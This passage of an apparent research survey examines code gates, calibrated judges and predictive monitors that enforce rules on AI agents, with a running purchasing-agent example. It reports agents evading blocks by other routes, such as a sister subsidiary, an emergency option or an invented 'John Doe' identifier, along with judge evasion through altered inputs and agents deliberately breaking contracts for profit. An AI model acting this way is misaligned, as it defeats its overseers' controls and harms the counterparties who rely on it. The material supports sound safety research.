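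Some changes between the check and the action are harmless, such as a supplier updating its phone number, so a guard that blocks after any change would also stop good orders. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tests for this with pairs of scenarios. Something changes before the agent acts in both scenarios, but the change makes the action wrong in only one.

It also matters where a gate gets its facts. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. A gate that read the booking database instead of the conversation led to the correct outcome in all 16 runs with two older models. Without it, the agents got at most one run in 16 right. For R1, the gate should likewise take the amount from the payment request and the supplier's identity from the company's records, not from the supplier's emails.

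### When R1 holds but its purpose fails

Suppose two companies that sell parts to the company are subsidiaries of the same corporate group. They are legally separate and have their own accounts, so the gate keeps a total for each, and the agent can spend $10,000 with each on the same day. The record is accurate, the gate works correctly and R1 holds, because the agent has spent no more than $10,000 with any supplier. But if the company introduced the cap to limit its exposure to any one business, this spending exceeds the intended limit by $10,000.

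The company can fix this by defining "supplier" as the whole corporate group and keeping one total per group. The gate then needs a reliable list of which companies own which, and somebody has to update it when ownership changes. If a trusted source adds the group's name to each payment, as the clock adds the day, the rule stays within the language that software can check. FORGE's rules could also follow a chain of ownership through several holding companies, because they can apply a relation repeatedly.

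The definition of a day still matters. The agent can spend $10,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $10,000 two minutes later without breaking R1. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period would prevent this, but that is a different rule, and no theorem about gates can establish which one the company meant.

Rules often diverge from their purpose when someone turns a written policy into code. Language models can do this translation, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model may leave out a clause, add a rule the text does not support or get a condition wrong. They recommend checking that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule follows from the text. A person at the company still has to resolve any ambiguity in the text.

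The measured results support this caution. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write rules for the household robot, about 96% of the tasks the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. A gate that enforced those rules perfectly would still let more than a quarter of the hazards through. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios. In a benchmark reported by Dantas and colleagues, language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language. Planning problems are more complicated than a spending cap, so R1 is probably easier to translate than these percentages suggest.

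A proof about the code does not remove this risk. In VeriGuard, a language model writes both the code and the conditions that the code has to meet. If it misreads the policy the same way both times, the proof succeeds and the gate enforces the wrong rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a user has to review the conditions by hand. In their component-by-component evaluation, the rate of successful attacks had already reached zero before the proof step, so the benchmark could not measure what the proof added.

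People also make mistakes when they write rules. Reddy and colleagues wrote a gate for changes to airline baggage that blocked 42 requests, 40 of which were part of the correct solution to the task. Running a new rule on a sample of past, legitimate orders would reveal such an error before it caused trouble. This test cannot reveal violations that the rule would miss, so the company also needs to try orders the gate should stop, including a pair of orders to two subsidiaries of the same group.

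### What blocking does to the work

On some tasks, a gate makes an agent more useful. Reddy and colleagues studied the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so the agent had no sign of a problem.

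The researchers added four gates, which checked cancellations, baggage changes, passenger numbers and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, with 250 runs per condition. A repeat with 750 new runs per condition showed nearly the same increase, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The benchmark scores the final state of the database, so a forbidden cancellation usually makes the task fail, and blocking it gives the agent another chance to succeed.

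In the first experiment, 25 of the 31 additional successes came from tasks in which a gate had blocked an action, which suggests that the gates caused most of the improvement. Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate, which made 161 blocks, all correct. The explanation the agent received with each block may account for part of the benefit, since the experiment did not rule this out by testing blocks without explanations. The researchers also tested the gates on the same set of tasks they had written them for. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that experiment.

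Palumbo and colleagues found a similar effect on the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. FORGE raised average success on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. In task-model combinations where it blocked at least one action, success rose by 31 percentage points. On retail tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. The likely reason, according to Reddy and colleagues, is that the retail tools already reject many forbidden requests, so a gate mostly repeats their checks. Their own retail gates lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8%. Most of that drop came from a programming error in one gate, and the difference could be due to chance.

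A gate seems to help when the forbidden action would have ruined the task, and to do harm when its rule also blocks legitimate ways of finishing it. The loss of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo is one example of this harm, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites another, in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from tests of two small open models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes. They rate the evidence as very weak because it comes from a single study.

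The study's figures don't suggest that blocking caused the failures. Agents completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks correctly and within the rules without the checker, and between 0% and 5.3% with it, depending on the model and the type of task. The checker was also a language model, so its errors are little evidence of how gates made of ordinary code would perform. The versions with planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text per task.

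The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and gave the agent access to the account, though it had not verified who the customer was. This agent had no checker, so it did not invent the name in response to a blocked action. Sah and colleagues point out that a text-only checker has trouble tracing where an identifier came from. They propose a gate that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. Ordinary code can enforce this rule because the violation occurs at a specific tool call and the gate has the earlier results.

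An agent also has to recover after a block, and many do so badly. In Sah and colleagues' study, agents completed at most about a quarter of the tasks in which the checker or the tools rejected an action. One of Reddy and colleagues' agents repeated a blocked request until the episode ended and failed the task in all five attempts.

The way a program responds to a violation greatly affects how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses while their agents were under attack. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the offending tool call, without an explanation, also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 44.6% of its tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised completion to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because nothing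 forced the agent to comply. Combining the block with the explanation stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks.

For the purchasing agent, the gate could therefore block the $1,500 order and report that the agent can still spend $1,300 with this supplier today. The agent might then order some of the goods now and the rest tomorrow, as the company would want. But agents under pressure to finish a job often look for another way. In Unfinished-Bench, they used an emergency option when the normal procedure blocked them. If the supplier has a sister company that sells the same parts, the agent can place the whole order there, and a gate that keeps a separate total for each subsidiary will allow it.

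## What can be guaranteed when a rule depends on meaning or prediction?

A gate made of ordinary code can enforce the agent's spending cap, but it cannot determine whether an email reveals the most the buyer would pay. For that rule, R3, the company needs a judge, which sometimes makes mistakes. The company can still get a weaker guarantee, which limits the average share of episodes in which a violation gets through. This guarantee holds only if real violations resemble the examples the company used to set the judge's threshold. A gate that rarely misses violations can also block a lot of useful work. In one of Ray's experiments, a gate that stopped most attacks blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls.

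### Misses and false blocks

A judge gives each proposed message a score, and the gate blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the judge gives 0.6 to an email with the line "we could just about match what you charged us last spring", which reveals the ceiling, and 0.7 to an email that only quotes the supplier's own list price. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both emails, 0.8 lets both through, and 0.65 blocks only the harmless one. No threshold gets both right, because the judge scored the harmless email higher than the violation.

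Ray's Theorem 2 gives the lowest rate of false blocks that any gate can achieve at each miss rate with the information it has. A gate reaches this limit by comparing how likely that information is if the message is a violation with how likely it is if the message is permitted, and blocking when the ratio is high enough. A better prompt for the judge may bring a gate closer to the limit, but cannot take it past the limit without a change in the information.

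More information can move the limit. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A judge that sees only the call cannot tell them apart. When the judges also saw the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 pairs and scored the two calls equally in the rest, and a half-billion-parameter judge scored them equally every time. For R3, the judge should therefore see the ceiling and all the earlier offers, but they will help only if the judge is capable enough to use them.

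### Setting the threshold from known violations

Ray sets the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that relies on how known examples rank and makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Suppose an episode has at most H messages, and the company accepts violations in at most a share δ of episodes. The method then has four steps:

1. People collect n messages that reveal the ceiling, and the judge scores each one.
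2. The company divides δ by H. The result is the share of violating messages that the gate may miss.
3. The company multiplies that share by n + 1 and rounds down to a whole number, k.
4. The k-th lowest of the n scores becomes the threshold, and the gate blocks every message that scores at least that high. If k is 0, the gate blocks everything.

The method assumes that a new violation is exchangeable with the n examples, meaning that all orders in which these n + 1 messages could have arrived are equally likely. If no scores tie, the new violation's score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The gate misses the violation only if its score is among the k lowest. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at most δ/H. Adding this risk over H messages gives at most δ for the episode, which is Ray's Theorem 4.

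In a 20-message negotiation with a 1% limit, δ/H is 0.05%. With 1,999 examples, k is 1 and the lowest score among them becomes the threshold, but with one fewer, k is 0 and the gate has to block every message. The company therefore needs about 2,000 examples of its agent revealing the ceiling, and a well-behaved agent will not produce them.

Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole episodes and doesn't divide by H. It uses the lowest-scoring violation in each episode, because the gate is most likely to miss that one. For a 1% limit, 99 episodes are then enough to avoid blocking everything. However, this version requires whole episodes to be exchangeable with future ones, including in how each negotiation unfolds.

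Exchangeability is hard to justify for R3. If the company pays people to write revealing emails, they will probably write fairly obvious ones, while the agent may reveal the ceiling through the spacing of its offers. Real violations would then score lower than the examples, and the gate would miss them at more than the calculated rate. A supplier who learns which phrasings get through can cause the same problem on purpose. The 1% is also an average over future episodes and possible sets of examples, so a company with an unlucky set may have a higher risk and no way of noticing.

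The guarantee covers only misses, so a gate that blocks every message satisfies it. To find out whether a calibrated gate is usable, the company has to measure separately how many permitted messages it blocks.

### What the low miss rate cost

Ray tried the method with 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo. Ray counted the 97 ordinary user tasks as permitted and the 35 attackers' goals as violations, then repeatedly used half of the violations to set the threshold and the other half to test it. With a target of 5% for a single action, all 23 judges had to block everything.

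The sample size explains this result, regardless of how good the judges are. Half of 35 is 17 or 18, and a 5% target needs at least 19 violations before k reaches 1. At a 10% target, k was 1, so a single low-scoring violation could lower the threshold for everything else. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, missed only 1% of violations at this setting but blocked 78% of the permitted tasks. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true rate could have been above 20%.

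Calibration blocks far fewer permitted calls when the judge separates the two groups well. On an easier set of 60 labelled tool calls, again with a 10% target, a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58% of permitted calls and a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3%. A company can't know in advance which of these results its rule will resemble. Whether a message reveals a ceiling price seems harder to judge than whether an agent is deleting files without permission, so the share of permitted messages blocked under R3 may well be closer to the high end.

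### What the agent does after a block

Those tests scored a fixed list of actions. In real use, the model reads that an action was blocked, and this changes what the agent proposes next. Ray therefore also ran a small agent with a gate on AgentDojo, for 949 episodes per condition. In every episode, text returned by a tool contained an attacker's instructions. Ray chose the thresholds by hand, so these gates had no certificate.

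| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented more attacks because it blocked far more calls. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this judge blocked 85% of calls and lowered task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

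Ray then compared matched episodes with and without each gate, on the 389 tasks where attacks sometimes worked. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the counts were 29 and 22. Removing actions from a fixed sequence could not make an attack succeed only with the gate on, so Ray concludes that blocks sometimes redirect the agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but some of these cases may be ordinary variation between runs. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in the first run of these tasks and 38 in the second.

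The theoretical point doesn't depend on those counts. Two purchasing agents may behave identically until a message is blocked. One then ends the negotiation, while the other writes a new email that may also reveal the ceiling. The gate has to block more messages from the agent that retries, including more harmless ones. Runs without a gate contain no blocks, so they look the same for both agents. Ray proves that no analysis of ungated runs and judge scores can determine how much useful work will be lost with a gate, so the company has to test the agent with the gate switched on.

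If the company does know how its agent responds to blocks, it can use Ray's Theorem 3 to find the rule that blocks the fewest permitted actions while keeping the risk of a violation within the limit. The method lists all the information the gate might have at each step, calculates how often each situation arises under each possible decision, and uses these frequencies to choose the gate's decisions. The best rule needs at most two fixed sets of instructions, with a random choice between them at the start of each episode.

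Ray gives a small example in which an agent makes one proposal and, if the gate blocks it, makes a second. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked proposal scored high, and 2% of the time if it scored low. The second proposal's own score is the same in both cases. With a 5% limit on violations, a gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and step, and 1.14 for a gate with one fixed threshold. A judge for R3 would similarly benefit from a record of what it has already blocked in the same negotiation.

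### When someone alters what the judge reads

Calibration on ordinary violations does not protect against someone who deliberately changes the text the judge sees. Altered inputs raised the miss rate for most of the judges Ray tested. By Theorem 5, if alterations can raise the chance of a miss by at most η per message, the limit for an episode of H messages rises from δ to δ + Hη. In a negotiation of 20 messages, an η of five percentage points is enough to raise the limit to 100%.

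The company could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, δ/H − η, but only if η is smaller than δ/H. For the 1% limit, this means that every possible alteration must increase misses by less than 0.05 percentage points. Testing some attacks can give a lower bound on η, but the company needs an upper bound. Ray lists a method for verifying such a bound as an open problem. The gates for R1 and R2 don't have this weakness, because they don't use the judge.

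### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some researchers argue that perfect guardrails are mathematically impossible. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved.

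The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". For any n, this statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. Suppose a checker could confirm the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some x, and then outputs x. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is large, the program is shorter than n bits, and since it outputs x, the confirmed statement is false. The checker therefore cannot confirm any of these statements for large n, although infinitely many are true.

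Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy does not follow from the proof alone. The true statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without any information about program length. The conclusion is also false for a guardrail that blocks every prompt. Vassilev extends the theorem to prompts of limited length, but the unprovable statement is again about program length. NIST's warning has better support from a practical fact, which is that language offers too many ways to disguise a request for anyone to list. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly, all of which make sense with or without the theorem.

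In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether an output is forbidden. They prove that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden, a guard can enforce the policy exactly by running that algorithm. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can use it to decide whether a text is forbidden. It tries prompts and random seeds until the model produces that text, which must happen eventually, and then checks whether the guard blocks it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts, since listing and correcting a finite number of errors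 would make the guard exact.

An algorithm can always check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether a sentence of arithmetic is false or whether a program would carry out a harmful action when run. If a policy bans all such sentences or programs, a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

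The theorem sets no minimum error rate, because infinitely many errors could all be in texts that nobody ever writes. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any chosen rate above zero, some guard catches every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted texts less often than that rate. It passes a finite list of common permitted texts and blocks everything else. For an undecidable policy, though, there is no general method of compiling such lists. The theorem also doesn't apply if outputs have a maximum length, as emails do in practice, because a finite table could then hold the right answer for every output. Such a table would be far too large to build, but this is a problem of size rather than undecidability.

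Actions can also be controlled exactly, even though no algorithm can tell from the text of every program whether it will ever make a forbidden payment. A gate can check each payment when the program requests it and refuse the forbidden ones, as long as it can check and block every action. This fails if the violation is the delivery of a message and the policy on messages is undecidable, because the gate would have to decide whether the text complies before delivering it.

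Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers procedures that read a program before it runs and check whether it keeps a secret. A program keeps the secret if it publishes the same sequence of values whichever of two values the secret has. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every program that keeps the secret without also accepting some that leak it, and that none can confirm every program that leaks the secret without also flagging some that keep it. Two sequences that have matched so far may differ later. If one sequence is shorter, the program may have stopped, which would be a leak, or it may only be slow.

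A time limit makes the question answerable, but in the worst case checking takes about as long as running the program for the whole period. However, in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction was not typical and came from programs built to cause it.

None of these theorems settles R3, partly because nobody has defined which messages reveal the ceiling. Pérez-Acle's definition of secrecy is too strict because every serious negotiation reveals something about the ceiling. For example, a buyer who accepts $49,000 and walks away at $51,000 behaves differently from one with a higher ceiling. A looser definition has to specify how much a supplier may learn, which depends on what the supplier already knows.

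The company can avoid part of the problem by turning R3 into a rule about actions. It could withhold the price ceiling from the agent and store it only in a gate that stops any order above that price. The agent can't quote a number it has never received, but it might still work out the ceiling by proposing orders at different prices and noting which ones the gate refuses. The gate should therefore pass orders above the ceiling to a person without telling the agent why. The agent would bargain less well, though, because it wouldn't know when to walk away.

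### Monitors that predict violations

R4, the promise to pay within seven days of delivery, depends on prediction rather than meaning. A monitor is useful only if it warns of a likely breach while there is still time to pay. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that uses earlier runs to estimate the probability of a violation.

ProbGuard reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of facts is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. If the stove came on in 31 of 184 moves from a state, the estimated probability is about 17%. It uses these estimates to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and it intervenes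 if that chance falls below a threshold.

In tests with a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o-mini, the researchers compared stopping the agent with warning it and letting it plan again:

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

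The trade-off resembles the one for judges. In a separate test on self-driving software, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a threshold of 30%, but its average warning before a violation ranged from 15.8 seconds in one scenario to 0.01 seconds in another. At 50%, it raised false alarms in 75% of safe runs, and at 70%, in all of them.

These results come without a formal guarantee. The researchers learned each model from 30 runs. They calculate that certifying the estimated probability to within ten percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and 530 to 100,000 for the household models. Even a certified estimate would be too coarse for many purposes, because it couldn't distinguish a 1% risk of late payment from an 11% risk.

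The certificate also assumes that the future depends only on the current state. Suppose the states for R4 record only whether the goods have arrived and how many days remain. The model may then put two orders in the same state even though the supplier has disputed only one of the invoices. More runs won't correct this error, because the states leave out the dispute, which affects what happens next.

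In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a language model labels events, such as the arrival of a valid invoice, and an ordinary program tracks whether the sequence of events complies with a rule in temporal logic. Another component samples possible continuations to estimate the risk of a future violation, so that the system can change the agent's input or replace its output before a violation occurs.

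Language models became less accurate at checking such rules as the gap between events and the number of rules grew. When a program kept track of the sequence, even small labelling models matched or outperformed frontier models that judged the whole log by themselves. For R4, the model would only have to recognise that an email confirms delivery, and the program would count the days. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their tracking method is sound under some conditions, but the method can't correct a wrong label. If the model overlooks the delivery, the program never starts counting the seven days. A company that wants a bound therefore has to estimate both how often the labels are wrong and how likely a violation is from each point onwards.

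### A bound on drift

An agent may also drift from its instructions during a long session. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes a software specification, called a contract, that sets out the conditions for starting, the rules that must hold throughout, the limits on the agent's actions and the ways to recover from a deviation. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if it complies with probability at least p, its deviations stay within a tolerance δ, and it recovers within k steps. This δ is a size of deviation, whereas Ray's δ is a probability.

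Bhardwaj proves that if the recovery rate γ is greater than the natural drift rate α, the expected drift stays within

D* = α/γ.

If drift grows at a constant rate α and recovery removes it at a rate of γ times its current size, the two balance when drift equals α/γ. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, they balance at a drift of 0.2.

Drift in this sense is a score that combines how far the agent falls short of its contract with how much its mix of actions has changed. It is not the probability of breaking a rule. An agent that keeps its usual mix of actions but sends one email with the ceiling price may have a low score. In 1,980 sessions with seven models, Bhardwaj reports drift bounds below 0.27, while compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%. A company that wants a limit on violations still has to estimate p, as well as α and γ for its own agent. Both α and γ can change with the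 model or the supplier. Recovery success rates ranged from 17% to 100% across models.

### Combining several guarantees

A company with several safeguards will want one figure for the whole system. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes three checks. The first checks the plan against the user's intentions and policies, the second checks whether current conditions allow the agent to act, and the third monitors the action as it happens. Each check relies on the previous one having worked. A care robot's plan, for example, may comply with every policy and still be wrong today because a medical procedure is under way in one of the rooms.

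Let A, B and C be the events that these three checks, in that order, deliver what they promise. The chance that all three do is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Someone therefore has to estimate how well the second check works on plans that the first has approved, and how well the last works when both earlier checks have succeeded. If only the three separate probabilities are available, a cautious bound still holds:

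P(A and B and C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2.

If each probability is 99%, the bound is 97%. Full independence would give 97.03%, so for reliable checks it hardly matters how their failures depend on one another. The difficulty is establishing each 99%, which the position paper lists as an open problem because the steps of an agent's run are not independent samples and conditions change after testing. The paper also lists extending the bounds to systems with several agents as an open problem.

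Dependence matters more when two judges check the same message and the gate blocks it if either objects. If each judge misses 10% of violations, the pair misses between 0% and 10%, depending on how often both miss the same ones. If each also blocks 10% of permitted messages, the pair blocks between 10% and 20% of them. Judges built on similar models may make the same mistakes, so the company has to measure how often both are wrong about the same message.

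The purchasing agent's rules can be combined in the same way. Suppose that in each episode the gate for R1 and R2 allows no violations, calibration limits misses of R3 to 1%, and a monitor puts the risk of breaking R4 at 2%. If all the assumptions hold, the average chance of breaking at least one rule is at most 3%. But if the estimate for R4 could be off by ten percentage points, as even a certified estimate from ProbGuard could be, the company can claim only that the chance is at most 13%.

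## Do agents keep the contracts they negotiate, and can the other side make them?

A monitor can warn that the final instalment (R4) is nearly due, but the warning won't make the agent pay if its goal rewards keeping the money. In simulated supply contracts, Sajja and Zimmermann found that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, while their partners were keeping it. The prompts made the agent's own payoff the priority and did not forbid a breach. Adding one sentence that either forbade a breach or mentioned future business prevented most of the breaches. But that sentence is in the buyer's prompt, which the supplier can't see or change, so the supplier needs another way to secure the payment.

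### Limits owed to the agent's own side

An agent negotiating a contract has to stay within its principal's limits. The most basic limit is the reservation price, the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a reservation price as a hard limit and had each model haggle over a single price in 1,800 episodes against a program with its own hidden limit. In a third of the episodes, no price satisfied both limits, so the right outcome was no deal.

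Seven of the 13 models had no critical violations, defined as going past the reservation price, naming a price outside the permitted range or making an invalid move. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, 2.06%, and was the only model to close a deal when no deal was possible, which it did in about one of 600 such episodes. For a model with no critical violations in 1,800 episodes, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.17% on the violation rate, though only for bargaining against this program.

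A company can't conclude from good prices that its agent stays within its limit. When GLM-5.1 reached a deal, it captured a larger share of the available gain than any other model, but it had critical violations in 1.33% of episodes. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro conceded quickly and got worse prices, yet it held to its limit when no deal was possible.

Agents do worse when they have to calculate the limit themselves. GPT-4o-mini never broke the stated limit in the main test, but in a commercial version with resale values, delivery costs and overheads, 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money.

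*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a similar weakness in supply chain bargaining. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a total payment while demand was uncertain, and the prompt told both to reject any deal with a negative expected profit. Each of nine models negotiated against itself, for 2,160 negotiations in total. One side accepted an expected loss in 19.2% of negotiations between the most basic models, 0.6% between mid-tier models and none between the three flagships. Nearly all the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that do not reason step by step before answering. In 79% of the loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

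Liang and Xu conclude that instructions in the prompt are enough for stronger models, while weaker ones need a separate program to verify the profit. Their data give some reason to use the program for stronger models too. When they paired flagship models from different companies, three of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Expected profit is given by a formula, so the program can calculate it with very little computation, provided the demand forecast is sound.

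*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, shows how much models have improved since. Nine models from that period bought and sold cars, electronics and houses. Buyers went over budget in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model, and sellers went below cost in 0.3% to 7.9%. The study also found a problem that a budget gate would not catch. The prompt told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Some sellers then based their offers on the budget, even when it was above the list price, and the buyers accepted.

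Buyers with large budgets also bargained less hard. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the budget levels with the best and worst discounts. All the overpriced purchases were within budget, so a gate that checked only the budget would have passed them. This is another reason to store the ceiling price in the gate and not reveal it to the agent.

### What it means to keep a contract

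Sajja and Zimmermann turn a contract into a test, C, on the complete history of payments and deliveries. C is 1 if the history satisfies every term and 0 if it does not. Each party has a policy, π₁ or π₂, which determines what it does in every situation. The two policies together comply with the contract if

P(C = 1 | π₁, π₂) ≥ 1 − ε.

In the experiments ε is 5%. The probability allows for bad luck, such as a caterer with a sensible plan losing its ingredients in transit. Compliance also depends on both sides. A caterer that needs the customer's first payment to buy ingredients can't keep the contract if the customer never pays. A company therefore has to study more than its own agent to bound the risk that a contract fails.

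Sajja and Zimmermann define three reference policies. A complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract, assuming the other side will keep it too. An exploiter ignores the contract and does whatever earns the most against a complier, which in the researchers' game means paying nothing or delivering nothing from the start. A conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, then stops performing. The researchers treat conditional compliance as the standard for a good contracting agent because it cooperates by default but does not keep performing for a side that cheats.

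### Contracts in a simulated catering business

In ContractSim, the researchers' test suite, a customer and a caterer agree on deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup over 11 weeks. The customer has $200 and can pay in the six odd-numbered weeks. The caterer starts with $20 or $40 and buys ingredients and delivers in the five even-numbered weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices fluctuate, part of each order goes missing and stock spoils, and only the caterer can see any of this. After signing, the two sides can't talk, renegotiate or get refunds.

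Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every combination and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. But only 77.4% of the contracts had at least a 95% chance of success if both sides tried to keep them, and about 15% left one side worse off than no deal would have. The agents also rarely included clauses for mishaps, such as one allowing a shortfall to be carried over to the next delivery. Suggesting such clauses in the prompt made them more common but did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

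To study performance separately from negotiation, Sajja and Zimmermann wrote 180 contracts of varying difficulty and ran 4,860 games in which at least one side was a program following a reference policy. These are the results against a conditional complier, which always kept the contract unless bad luck prevented it or the agent broke it first:

| Agent | Games in which it broke the contract first | Deliberate share of classified breaches | Average payoff |
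|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | $366 |
| Customer: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | $356 |
| Customer: Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | $347 |
| Customer: conditional complier | 0% | – | $344 |
| Supplier: Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | $54 |
| Supplier: GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | $55 |
| Supplier: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | $41 |
| Supplier: conditional complier | 2.8% | – | $49 |

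As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically made every payment except the last, which it withheld once the caterer had delivered everything. This earned it about $22 more per game than a conditional complier. It still met its obligations in 83% of payment weeks. A buyer's agent with an 83% compliance rate per payment may therefore have broken nearly every contract it signed, so a supplier should ask for the rate per contract.

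Suppliers broke contracts at a different point. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then stopped, after reasoning that it would lose less money by giving up the payments than by continuing to deliver.

Difficulty does not explain most of the breaches. In the environments with random losses, agents broke contracts about as often when they had a 95% chance of being able to keep them as when they had a 55% chance. Adding clauses that excused shortfalls did not help either. This is unsurprising for customers, because spoiled tomatoes do not make it harder for them to pay.

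About two-thirds of Gemini's classified breaches as a supplier were planning failures, in which it planned to deliver but lacked the ingredients or cash, or did not follow its plan. A penalty will do little to prevent such failures, which call for better planning or a contract with more slack.

The figures on motive come from a judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which read the agents' reasoning once and sorted the breaches by motive. It had no usable reasoning for 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer. The timing of the breaches still supports the judge's classification, because an agent that had misunderstood the payment schedule would be unlikely to wait so consistently until the last delivery had arrived.

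### What the agents had been told to do

The customer agent's instructions were to perform the contract, but it could choose how much to pay each week. Its priority was to be its private utility, defined as the money left over plus the value of the food. It was also told that a payment could be $0 and that there were no refunds. An agent that follows these instructions literally should withhold the last payment.

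The 90% figure therefore measures how one model behaves when a breach is profitable and no rule forbids it. It doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary business, where a prompt may well tell them to honour agreements. Differences in instructions may also explain much of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' results. Their models almost never went past a reservation price, but the prompt presented it as a hard limit.

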